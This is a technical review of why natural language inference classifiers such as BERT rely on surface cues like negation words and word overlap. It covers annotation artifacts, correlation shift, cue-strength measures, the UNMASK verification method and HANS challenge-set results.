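# Why language understanding models fail when surface cues stop predicting the label

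## Surface cues and what changes when a benchmark shifts

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Developers usually train it on examples labelled by people, then test it on other examples from the same collection. A high test score may mean that the classifier has learned what the text means, or that it has learned a surface cue, a property such as a negation word that happens to go with one label in that collection. If developers then apply the classifier to text in which the cue goes with other labels, its accuracy can fall below random guessing, even though the task and what counts as a correct answer have not changed.

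### Natural language inference and its datasets

Researchers have studied this failure most closely in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise entails the hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is true, which is a looser standard than logical entailment.

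Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, with about 2,500 crowd workers. Given the caption of a photo but not the photo, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral). The corpus has 570,152 pairs, split equally among the three labels. About a tenth of the pairs each got labels from four more people, and for 98% of those pairs at least three of the five labels agreed.

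That check only catches wrong labels, so it misses habits of phrasing. "The dogs are not running" is a correct contradiction of the premise above, no matter how many workers write their contradictions by adding "not".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build a more varied corpus, MultiNLI (or MNLI). The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The training data covers only five genres, so the corpus has a matched test set from those five and a mismatched test set from the other five. NLI was favored as a benchmark on the grounds that the only hard machine learning problem it requires solving is how to represent what sentences mean. This is true only if a model can't predict the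 label without using the meaning.

Many studies of surface cues start from BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. During pretraining, the network also learns to tell whether one passage follows another in the source text.

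The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the network to one labelled dataset. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between them. The network produces a vector C at the front marker, and a new output layer W turns it into one probability per label, softmax(CWᵀ). The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Fine-tuning makes three passes over the data, adjusting W and all the pretrained parameters (110 million in the smaller version of BERT and 340 million in the larger) to lower the average loss. Minimising average training loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

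The two versions reached 84.6% and 86.7% accuracy on the matched MNLI test, compared with 36.5% for always choosing the most frequent label. But a model can lower its loss by using any property of a sentence pair that helps predict the worker's label, whether or not that property is relevant to inference.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution data) but fails on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data).

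Their toy example is a small network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The in-distribution test has the same regularities, so accuracy on it does not reveal which rule the network uses. When the experimenters broke the link between position and category, accuracy dropped to random guessing, which showed that the network had been using position. In an essay for general readers, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, three of the same authors point out that shape and position are equally valid solutions given the training data, and the preference for shape comes from people.

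Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar result for BERT, which did better than chance on a dataset of arguments by detecting the word "not" and fell to chance once the superficial correlations were removed. Scale has not removed the problem in models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models of this kind using 124 misleading regularities and found that even the strongest models of the time frequently relied on them.

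### What changes between training and test

A formal account has to state which part of the data changes. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, represent an input x by two components. The biased features b(x) are things like particular word choices. The content g(x) is the meaning of the two sentences. They assume that b and g are independent of each other given the label y. By the chain rule, the joint probability of b, g and y is p(b) p(y | b) p(g | y, b), and the independence assumption removes b from the last factor:

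p(x, y) = p(g | y) p(y | b) p(b)

Let P and Q be the distributions from which the training and test data are drawn, with probabilities p and q. The cue b is equally common in both, so q(b) = p(b). Each label y goes with the same kinds of content g, so q(g | y) = p(g | y). Only the relationship between the cue and the label differs, so q(y | b) ≠ p(y | b). This is called a correlation shift. In NLI, crowd workers in a hurry negate the premise to write a contradiction, so "not" becomes associated with the contradiction label in P. The people who later use the system write "not" for other reasons. A model that has learned this association may then judge that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

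He and colleagues argue that "it is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." Deleting every "not" from the training data would remove the cue, but it would also change what the sentences mean and take away words the classifier needs to do the task properly.

The factorisation also shows why a classifier that learns P accurately can still fail on Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the whole input is proportional to p(g | y) p(y | b). Suppose there are two labels and the cue points to the right one 90% of the time. A classifier that has learned P perfectly multiplies the odds of the label that the cue favours by 0.9/0.1, or nine. The content must then be more than nine times as probable under the other label to outweigh the cue. If the link reverses in Q, the correct factor becomes one ninth, and the classifier's odds are wrong by a factor of 81.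 This makes no difference when the content leaves no doubt about the label, so the errors fall on pairs whose content gives the classifier only weak evidence about the label.

The independence assumption fits real sentences badly, since "not" is both a cue and part of the meaning. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, do not make this assumption. They split the input into a subset B and the remainder R, and define a structural bias as a case where B alone predicts the label although people would say it should not. B can be the hypothesis, or the words that the premise and hypothesis share. Their definition covers more cases, but it describes a single dataset and does not specify how the test data differ. The factorisation, though an idealisation, describes that difference more clearly.

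### Two other kinds of shift

Correlation shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift and label shift, two better-known changes that *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the probability of a label given the full input, p(y | x), stays fixed. Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays fixed. The paper's example of label shift is a pneumonia detector that is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still used during an outbreak, when more patients have pneumonia but it looks the same on an X-ray. He et al. use "label shift" for a change in p(y | b), which this report calls correlation shift.

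MNLI's mismatched test changes little except the inputs. The smaller version of BERT did only slightly worse on it, scoring 83.4% on new genres compared with 84.6% on familiar ones. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under similar instructions, so their habits of phrasing probably carried over. A good mismatched score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on surface cues.

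The same shift can be a covariate shift or a correlation shift, depending on whether one conditions on the whole input x or only on a surface cue b. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies HANS, a test set in which words shared by the two sentences often suggest the wrong label, as covariate shift because the task is unchanged. If the two sentences together determine the label, p(y | x) is the same in training and test, and only the mix of inputs differs. But among inputs that share a given cue, the labels occur in different proportions, so p(y | b) has changed and HANS can also be called a correlation shift.

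A single test can also combine several changes. Some "stress tests" for NLI append phrases such as "false is not true" to a sentence, which adds a negation word without affecting the answer. He et al. note that this weakens negation as a cue but also makes the input look unlike anything in training. When they tested a simple classifier based on word overlap and negation, it lost little accuracy on the stress tests, which suggests that the odd phrases also disturb stronger models in some other way.

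### The arithmetic of a rule that follows only the cue

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue with two values, each pointing to one label. In 90% of the training pairs, the cue points to the correct label. A rule that predicts the label from the cue alone scores 90% on the training data and on any in-distribution test. The rule scores 50% on test data where the cue is uninformative, and 10%, far below chance, where the cue points to the wrong label in 90% of pairs.

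Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call an example bias-aligned if a rule based on the cue classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if such a rule gets it wrong. With these terms the sum extends to any model. If a share r of the test pairs is aligned, then

accuracy = r × (accuracy on aligned pairs) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting pairs)

The cue-only rule scores 100% on aligned pairs and 0% on conflicting ones. The table compares it with two hypothetical models. One partly relies on the cue and scores 98% on aligned pairs and 60% on conflicting ones. The other doesn't use the cue and scores 85% on both.

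| Aligned share of test pairs | Cue-only rule | Partial reliance | No reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 94.2% | 85% |
| 50% (cue uninformative) | 50% | 79% | 85% |
| 10% (link reversed) | 10% | 63.8% | 85% |

The model that doesn't rely on the cue scores lowest on the in-distribution test, so a leaderboard based on that test would favour the wrong model. The partly reliant model never drops below chance, even when the link between cue and label reverses, so a score above 50% on a reversed test does not prove that a model ignores the cue. The gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting pairs is a better indicator.

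Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure the size of the shift itself. They hold the labelling rule and the class frequencies fixed, so that neither can explain a fall in accuracy, and look at features that do not determine the label. Features that occur in only one of the two datasets produce what they call diversity shift. Features that occur in both, but with different label proportions, produce correlation shift. For a cue with separate values, their measure of correlation shift is

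D = ½ Σ_b √(p(b) q(b)) Σ_y |p(y | b) − q(y | b)|

The square root gives little weight to cues that are rare in either dataset. In the example above, D is 0.4 when the cue becomes uninformative and 0.8 when the link reverses, matching the 40 and 80 points that the cue-only rule loses.

Asael and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it reached 70.8% accuracy on the ordinary test. On a "hard" subset of pairs that an earlier hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, it reached 32.1%, about chance for three labels. Some of that drop follows from how the subset was selected. But BERT with access to both sentences also fell, from 90.5% to 80.6%, as we would expect if it relied partly on cues in the hypothesis.

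Models do not always rely on a strong cue. Nam and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time, then tested them on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased images. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the cue, scored 99.97%. The correlation hurt performance only when the cue was easier to learn than the intended property. The number of training examples that conflict with the cue also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes that a learner can use these examples to avoid the cue.

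### What each kind of study can show

Word counts per label and partial-input baselines (classifiers that see only part of the input, such as the hypothesis) show that a cue predicts the label in a dataset, but not that a model with the full input uses the cue. Testing that requires intervening on the model or its input. *UNMASK* (2026) pursues this kind of causal verification for text classifiers.

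Challenge sets test a finished model directly, using examples built so that a known cue no longer predicts the label. However, the sentences may be unusual in other ways, as with the stress tests. Shifts between existing text collections are more realistic, but topic, style and annotators tend to change along with the cue, so it is harder to tell what caused a drop in accuracy. Experimenters can also plant an artificial cue in the training data, which lets them control its strength exactly and measure accuracy as the link between cue and label weakens or reverses. Natural cues may behave differently, though, because they are subtler and harder to separate from meaning.

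Mathematical analysis can show why training favours a cue, under assumptions simple enough to permit a proof. Researchers can also retrain a model on different data or with a different objective to test whether this reduces its reliance on the cue, and whether the gain extends beyond the cue they targeted.

A further difficulty with large language models is that outsiders often cannot access the training data. The 2022 survey uses the term "assumed shift" when nobody has checked that training and test data differ. Without that check, a high score may come from test items the model has memorised. The title of *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) mentions this possibility alongside shortcuts.

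## Measuring surface cues in training data

Researchers can find surface cues without building a shifted test set. One method is a partial-input baseline, such as a natural language inference classifier that is given only the hypothesis and not the premise. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label, the wording of the hypotheses must contain some information about the label.

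### What the hypothesis alone gives away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, where that baseline is about 35%, it scored 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched test, which covers genres absent from the training data. The two MultiNLI scores are close, so the workers' phrasing habits probably carry over to new genres.

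Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of them, with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and 55.5% on MultiNLI, and only matched that baseline on the other four. Its relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label.

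A high score can also have other causes. One of the ten datasets has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", and the network labelled 86.6% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that saw both sentences. The network could do this by using knowledge about the world, learning which kinds of things are sentient. In another dataset, a program had made hypotheses by replacing words, which often produced an ungrammatical sentence that the premise did not entail. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of these hypotheses by hand and found that 88% of those the network correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly called not entailed.

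The score also depends on the classifier. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained network, which reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. The hypothesis-only score is lower than fastText's seven years earlier, so such a score is only a lower bound on how well the hypotheses predict the label. A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of surface cues either, since a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap.

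Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This does not follow, because a model that uses both sentences may label the same pairs correctly without relying on those correlations.

### Habits of crowd workers

Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that the writing task leaves in the data, and trace them to shortcuts workers took to write quickly. To write an entailed hypothesis, workers often made the premise more general, describing a dog as an "animal" or a beach as "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added plausible details, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason or purpose. For contradictions, they used "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo caption. The word "cat" is also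 more common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these cues, since their example about two dogs uses "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick" in the same ways. Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

Some of these links are almost perfect. Román Jaimes found "nobody is" 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in a contradiction, and "is sleeping" 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. But each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so a classifier needs many such cues to reach 67% accuracy.

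### Measuring the strength of a cue

The table gives counts for one cue, a negation word in the hypothesis, in 1,500 MultiNLI pairs. The counts are reconstructed from summary figures in *UNMASK*.

| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 158 | 139 | 297 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

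PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here 53.2% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 33.3% of all hypotheses, so the PMI is log(0.532/0.333), or 0.47. The odds ratio divides the odds of a contradiction when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent, which gives (158/139) / (342/861) = 2.86. By both measures, negation words are clearly linked to contradiction, yet 68% of the contradictions contain no negation word.

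PMI takes no account of how common a word is. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible PMI. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing it, which pushes rare words down the list. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third for SNLI. For the negation words in the table, z is 7.3. A word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact, because the threshold is corrected for testing 28,000 different words.

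This test detects weak links that PMI misses. Román Jaimes counted "in the" 33,127 times in SNLI, 42% of them in contradictions. Its PMI is only 0.23, but its z is above 30. Gardner and colleagues found similar links for many common words, including "for" and "to" with the neutral label and "there" with entailment. However, a high z only shows that a link is unlikely to be due to chance. In a large dataset, even a link too weak to matter can have a high z.

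### Is every correlation an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, p(y | xᵢ) is 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that language understanding tasks should be competency problems, so any link between a single word and a label is an artifact. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the link is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they object to using such data to test whether a machine understands language.

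They also model how people produce artifacts. Suppose a feature goes equally often with labels 1 and 0, but whenever a writer thinks of an example with the feature and label 0, the writer rejects it with probability r and tries again. For every example with label 1 that gets into the dataset, 1 − r examples with label 0 do, so

p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer rejects half of these examples, two thirds of those that remain have label 1. Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but shared instructions can bias them all in the same direction.

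Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this treats two kinds of cue as one. A film director's name may correlate with positive reviews, but replacing the name doesn't change the sentiment. Negation, however, can affect the correct label. "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and nobody could label the pair correctly without knowing whether the "not" was there.

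They express the difference with two probabilities. Let Y(X = x) be the label an example would have if feature X were set to x. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the cue and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to an example with another label would produce the label:

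PN = p(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)

PS = p(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

The director's name has a low PN and a low PS. Negation has a high PN but a low PS, because "not" produces a contradiction only with the right premise. To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the cue in a random set of 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but punctuation scored far lower than the other two cues.

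A model should ignore the director's name but take negation into account, and relying on negation is a mistake only when the model neglects the rest of the input. Joshi and colleagues show that this difference between cues also affects training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained variant of BERT, on MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, which may require world knowledge that high-overlap pairs do not. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, they found no large gap in performance between pairs with and without the cue.

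Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a word can be correlated with the label even if changing the word would never change the label. Word counts therefore cannot distinguish such words from those that do affect the label.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. Changing either feature always changes the label, so both are necessary, yet neither predicts the label on its own. A dataset can therefore contain necessary features and still be a competency problem. The two positions disagree about ordinary text, where words like "amazing" and "not" appear more often with some labels partly because of what they mean. Gardner and colleagues want datasets that remove such correlations, while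 Joshi and colleagues do not regard a correlation that comes from meaning as spurious in itself.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in the model

A model that reads both sentences may still ignore the cues in its training data. To check whether models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues trained three leading models of the time on both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 72.7% on the "hard" pairs that fastText had got wrong. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is far higher than the cues in the hypothesis could explain.

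Gardner and colleagues tested a model more directly by giving it a single word as the premise or the hypothesis and leaving the other sentence empty. They used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability when the word had a high z, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. It had therefore learned the associations, but they acknowledge that it may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

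Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person who would learn to use artifacts if they had to label hypotheses without premises, but might still do the task properly when given both sentences. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. To test whether it used the premise, they took test pairs that a simpler classifier had labeled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from counts of words and phrases. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

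A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get every rewritten pair wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 SNLI pairs right, while the word-count classifier got 16%. Results on 300 pairs from a related task were similar. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but its accuracy was 18 points lower than on ordinary SNLI pairs. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, getting 42% right. This could be because the details workers add to neutral hypotheses still pulled the model towards "neutral", though some of the rewritten pairs may be harder.

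*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

### Finding and verifying cues automatically

Srikanth and Rudinger showed that a model uses the premise, but they did not identify which surface cues it also uses. *UNMASK* tries to identify these cues one at a time. The search starts with 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads the pairs in small batches without the labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. The test for negation, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words. A second language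 model, Qwen3-32B, looks for errors in the code, and GPT-4o corrects them. After near-duplicates were removed, 172 of the original 625 candidates remained.

The program then runs every test on all 5,000 pairs and sets 30% of them aside. It keeps a cue if the cue is significantly linked to a label in the remaining 70%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the same holds in the 30% set aside. It picks the final ten using a score that combines odds ratio, precision (the share of pairs with the cue that have the label) and coverage (the share of pairs with the label that have the cue).

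To test a model, the program first takes pairs in which the cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that wrong label more often than when the cue is absent. All ten cues passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o then edits pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being shown the correct label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o edits the pair again.

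Finally, the program compares the probability the model gives the cue's label before and after the edit. A cue counts as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Since the correct label stays the same, a model that understood both sentences should hardly change its answer. The method is therefore suitable even for necessary cues like negation.

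| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in probability (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
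| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
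| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

*UNMASK* verified nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. Three of the cues are versions of word overlap, so these totals overstate how varied the cues are. Although both models learned from the same data, three cues that affected BERT had little effect on RoBERTa.

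The cue that failed the test on both models has the highest odds ratio, and *UNMASK* treats this as evidence that a strong link in the data need not affect a model. This evidence is weak because there were only 27 edited pairs. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words did, but the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is therefore still unclear whether the models use this cue.

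The edits also introduce error. When a person checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs, five no longer clearly had the original label. If a tenth of the contradictions had become neutral, even a perfect model would give "contradiction" less probability, by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as several of the effects in the table. All five were borderline, so the true distortion is probably smaller. An edit can also remove too little. In one published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The sentence was still negated, but the code counted the cue as removed because "cannot" is not among the 21 negation words. GPT-4o also often removes several cues from a pair at once, so the fall in probability may be larger than removing any one of them would cause.

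The search can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which leaves out topic and style. GPT-4o's training data also probably included research on negation and word overlap, so its success in proposing these cues is weak evidence that the method would work well on a dataset nobody has studied.

*UNMASK* also tested BERT on two collections of film reviews. It found ten word patterns in each collection strongly linked to positive or negative sentiment. Five in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and none passed. Removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. The paper's explanation is that words like "terrible" express the very thing the task measures. But an edited review has to stay negative, so it usually still contains other negative words, and BERT could be relying on those. This test used one model and one training run.

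Verifying a cue doesn't establish whether a model should use it. In the results for toxic online comments, all ten cues passed on both models. Several were words for religious or racial groups, which a model should not treat as signs of toxicity. But the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points on BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which a human moderator would also consider.

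## Test sets built so that the cue misleads

A model that relies on a cue should make predictable mistakes, giving the label the cue points to even when that label is wrong. Researchers can check this with challenge sets. The best-known ones date from 2018 and 2019, so most of the published scores are for BERT and older networks and are now mainly of historical interest.

### HANS and its three heuristics

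In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS test set to check whether NLI models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. They started from three heuristics that a model might learn instead of inference.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Pair where the rule works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
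| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

The heuristics are nested. Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. All three usually give the right answer in the MNLI training data:

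| MNLI training pairs that fit the heuristic | Entailed | Not entailed | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (includes the rows below) | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence (includes the row below) | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 conflicting pairs may do little to keep a model from learning the lexical overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise is negated. The other 128 include pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". They are about one in 3,000 of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model that gets them all wrong loses almost no average accuracy.

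### Templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate enough conflicting pairs. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them.

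The researchers kept the three heuristics apart. A hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is never a subsequence of its premise, and one in the subsequence part is never a constituent. They also controlled for two other explanations of a model's answers, implausible sentences and unfamiliar grammar. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, so they chose nouns and verbs that make sense in every combination the templates produce. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model would have little basis for learning this if "believed" was always followed by a person in its training examples. For such templates, they therefore used verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction the template needs.

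HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a non-entailed pair is neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, and its neutral and contradiction predictions both count as non-entailment. Merging these two labels before training gave similar results.

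### Results by heuristic and by sentence type

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention compares the words of the two sentences but ignores word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical parse. The fourth model is the smaller version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
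|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models predicted entailment for nearly every pair, whether or not that was correct. BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap, but only on some sentence types. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps ("The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators") and passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers"). It scored 18% on premises with a relative clause, 25% on premises with a prepositional phrase, and 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists".

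BERT's 39% accuracy on the non-entailed conjunction pairs overstates how well it understood conjunctions. It predicted entailment for 61% of those pairs and for 77% of the pairs from the matching template where the hypothesis does follow, a difference of only 16 points. The 77% was also its lowest score on any entailed type. BERT seems to have been less inclined to predict entailment whenever the premise had a conjunction.

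The constituent results are better evidence that BERT sometimes used the meaning of a word. It predicted entailment for practically every clause introduced by a word like "because", but for only about half of those introduced by "if" or "unless", which do not imply that the clause is true. However, when the hypothesis was the main clause of an "if" or "unless" sentence, BERT's accuracy was 0%. For example, it concluded from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" that the doctors resigned.

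A lack of grammatical knowledge probably doesn't explain the failure on swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They argue that BERT could represent this difference, but that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it for inference. SPINN's results suggest that the data isn't the only cause. SPINN learned from the same pairs and did better than ESIM on the subsequence and constituent parts, so a suitable model must be able to find some evidence against the heuristics in MNLI.

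### Why a score far below chance is informative

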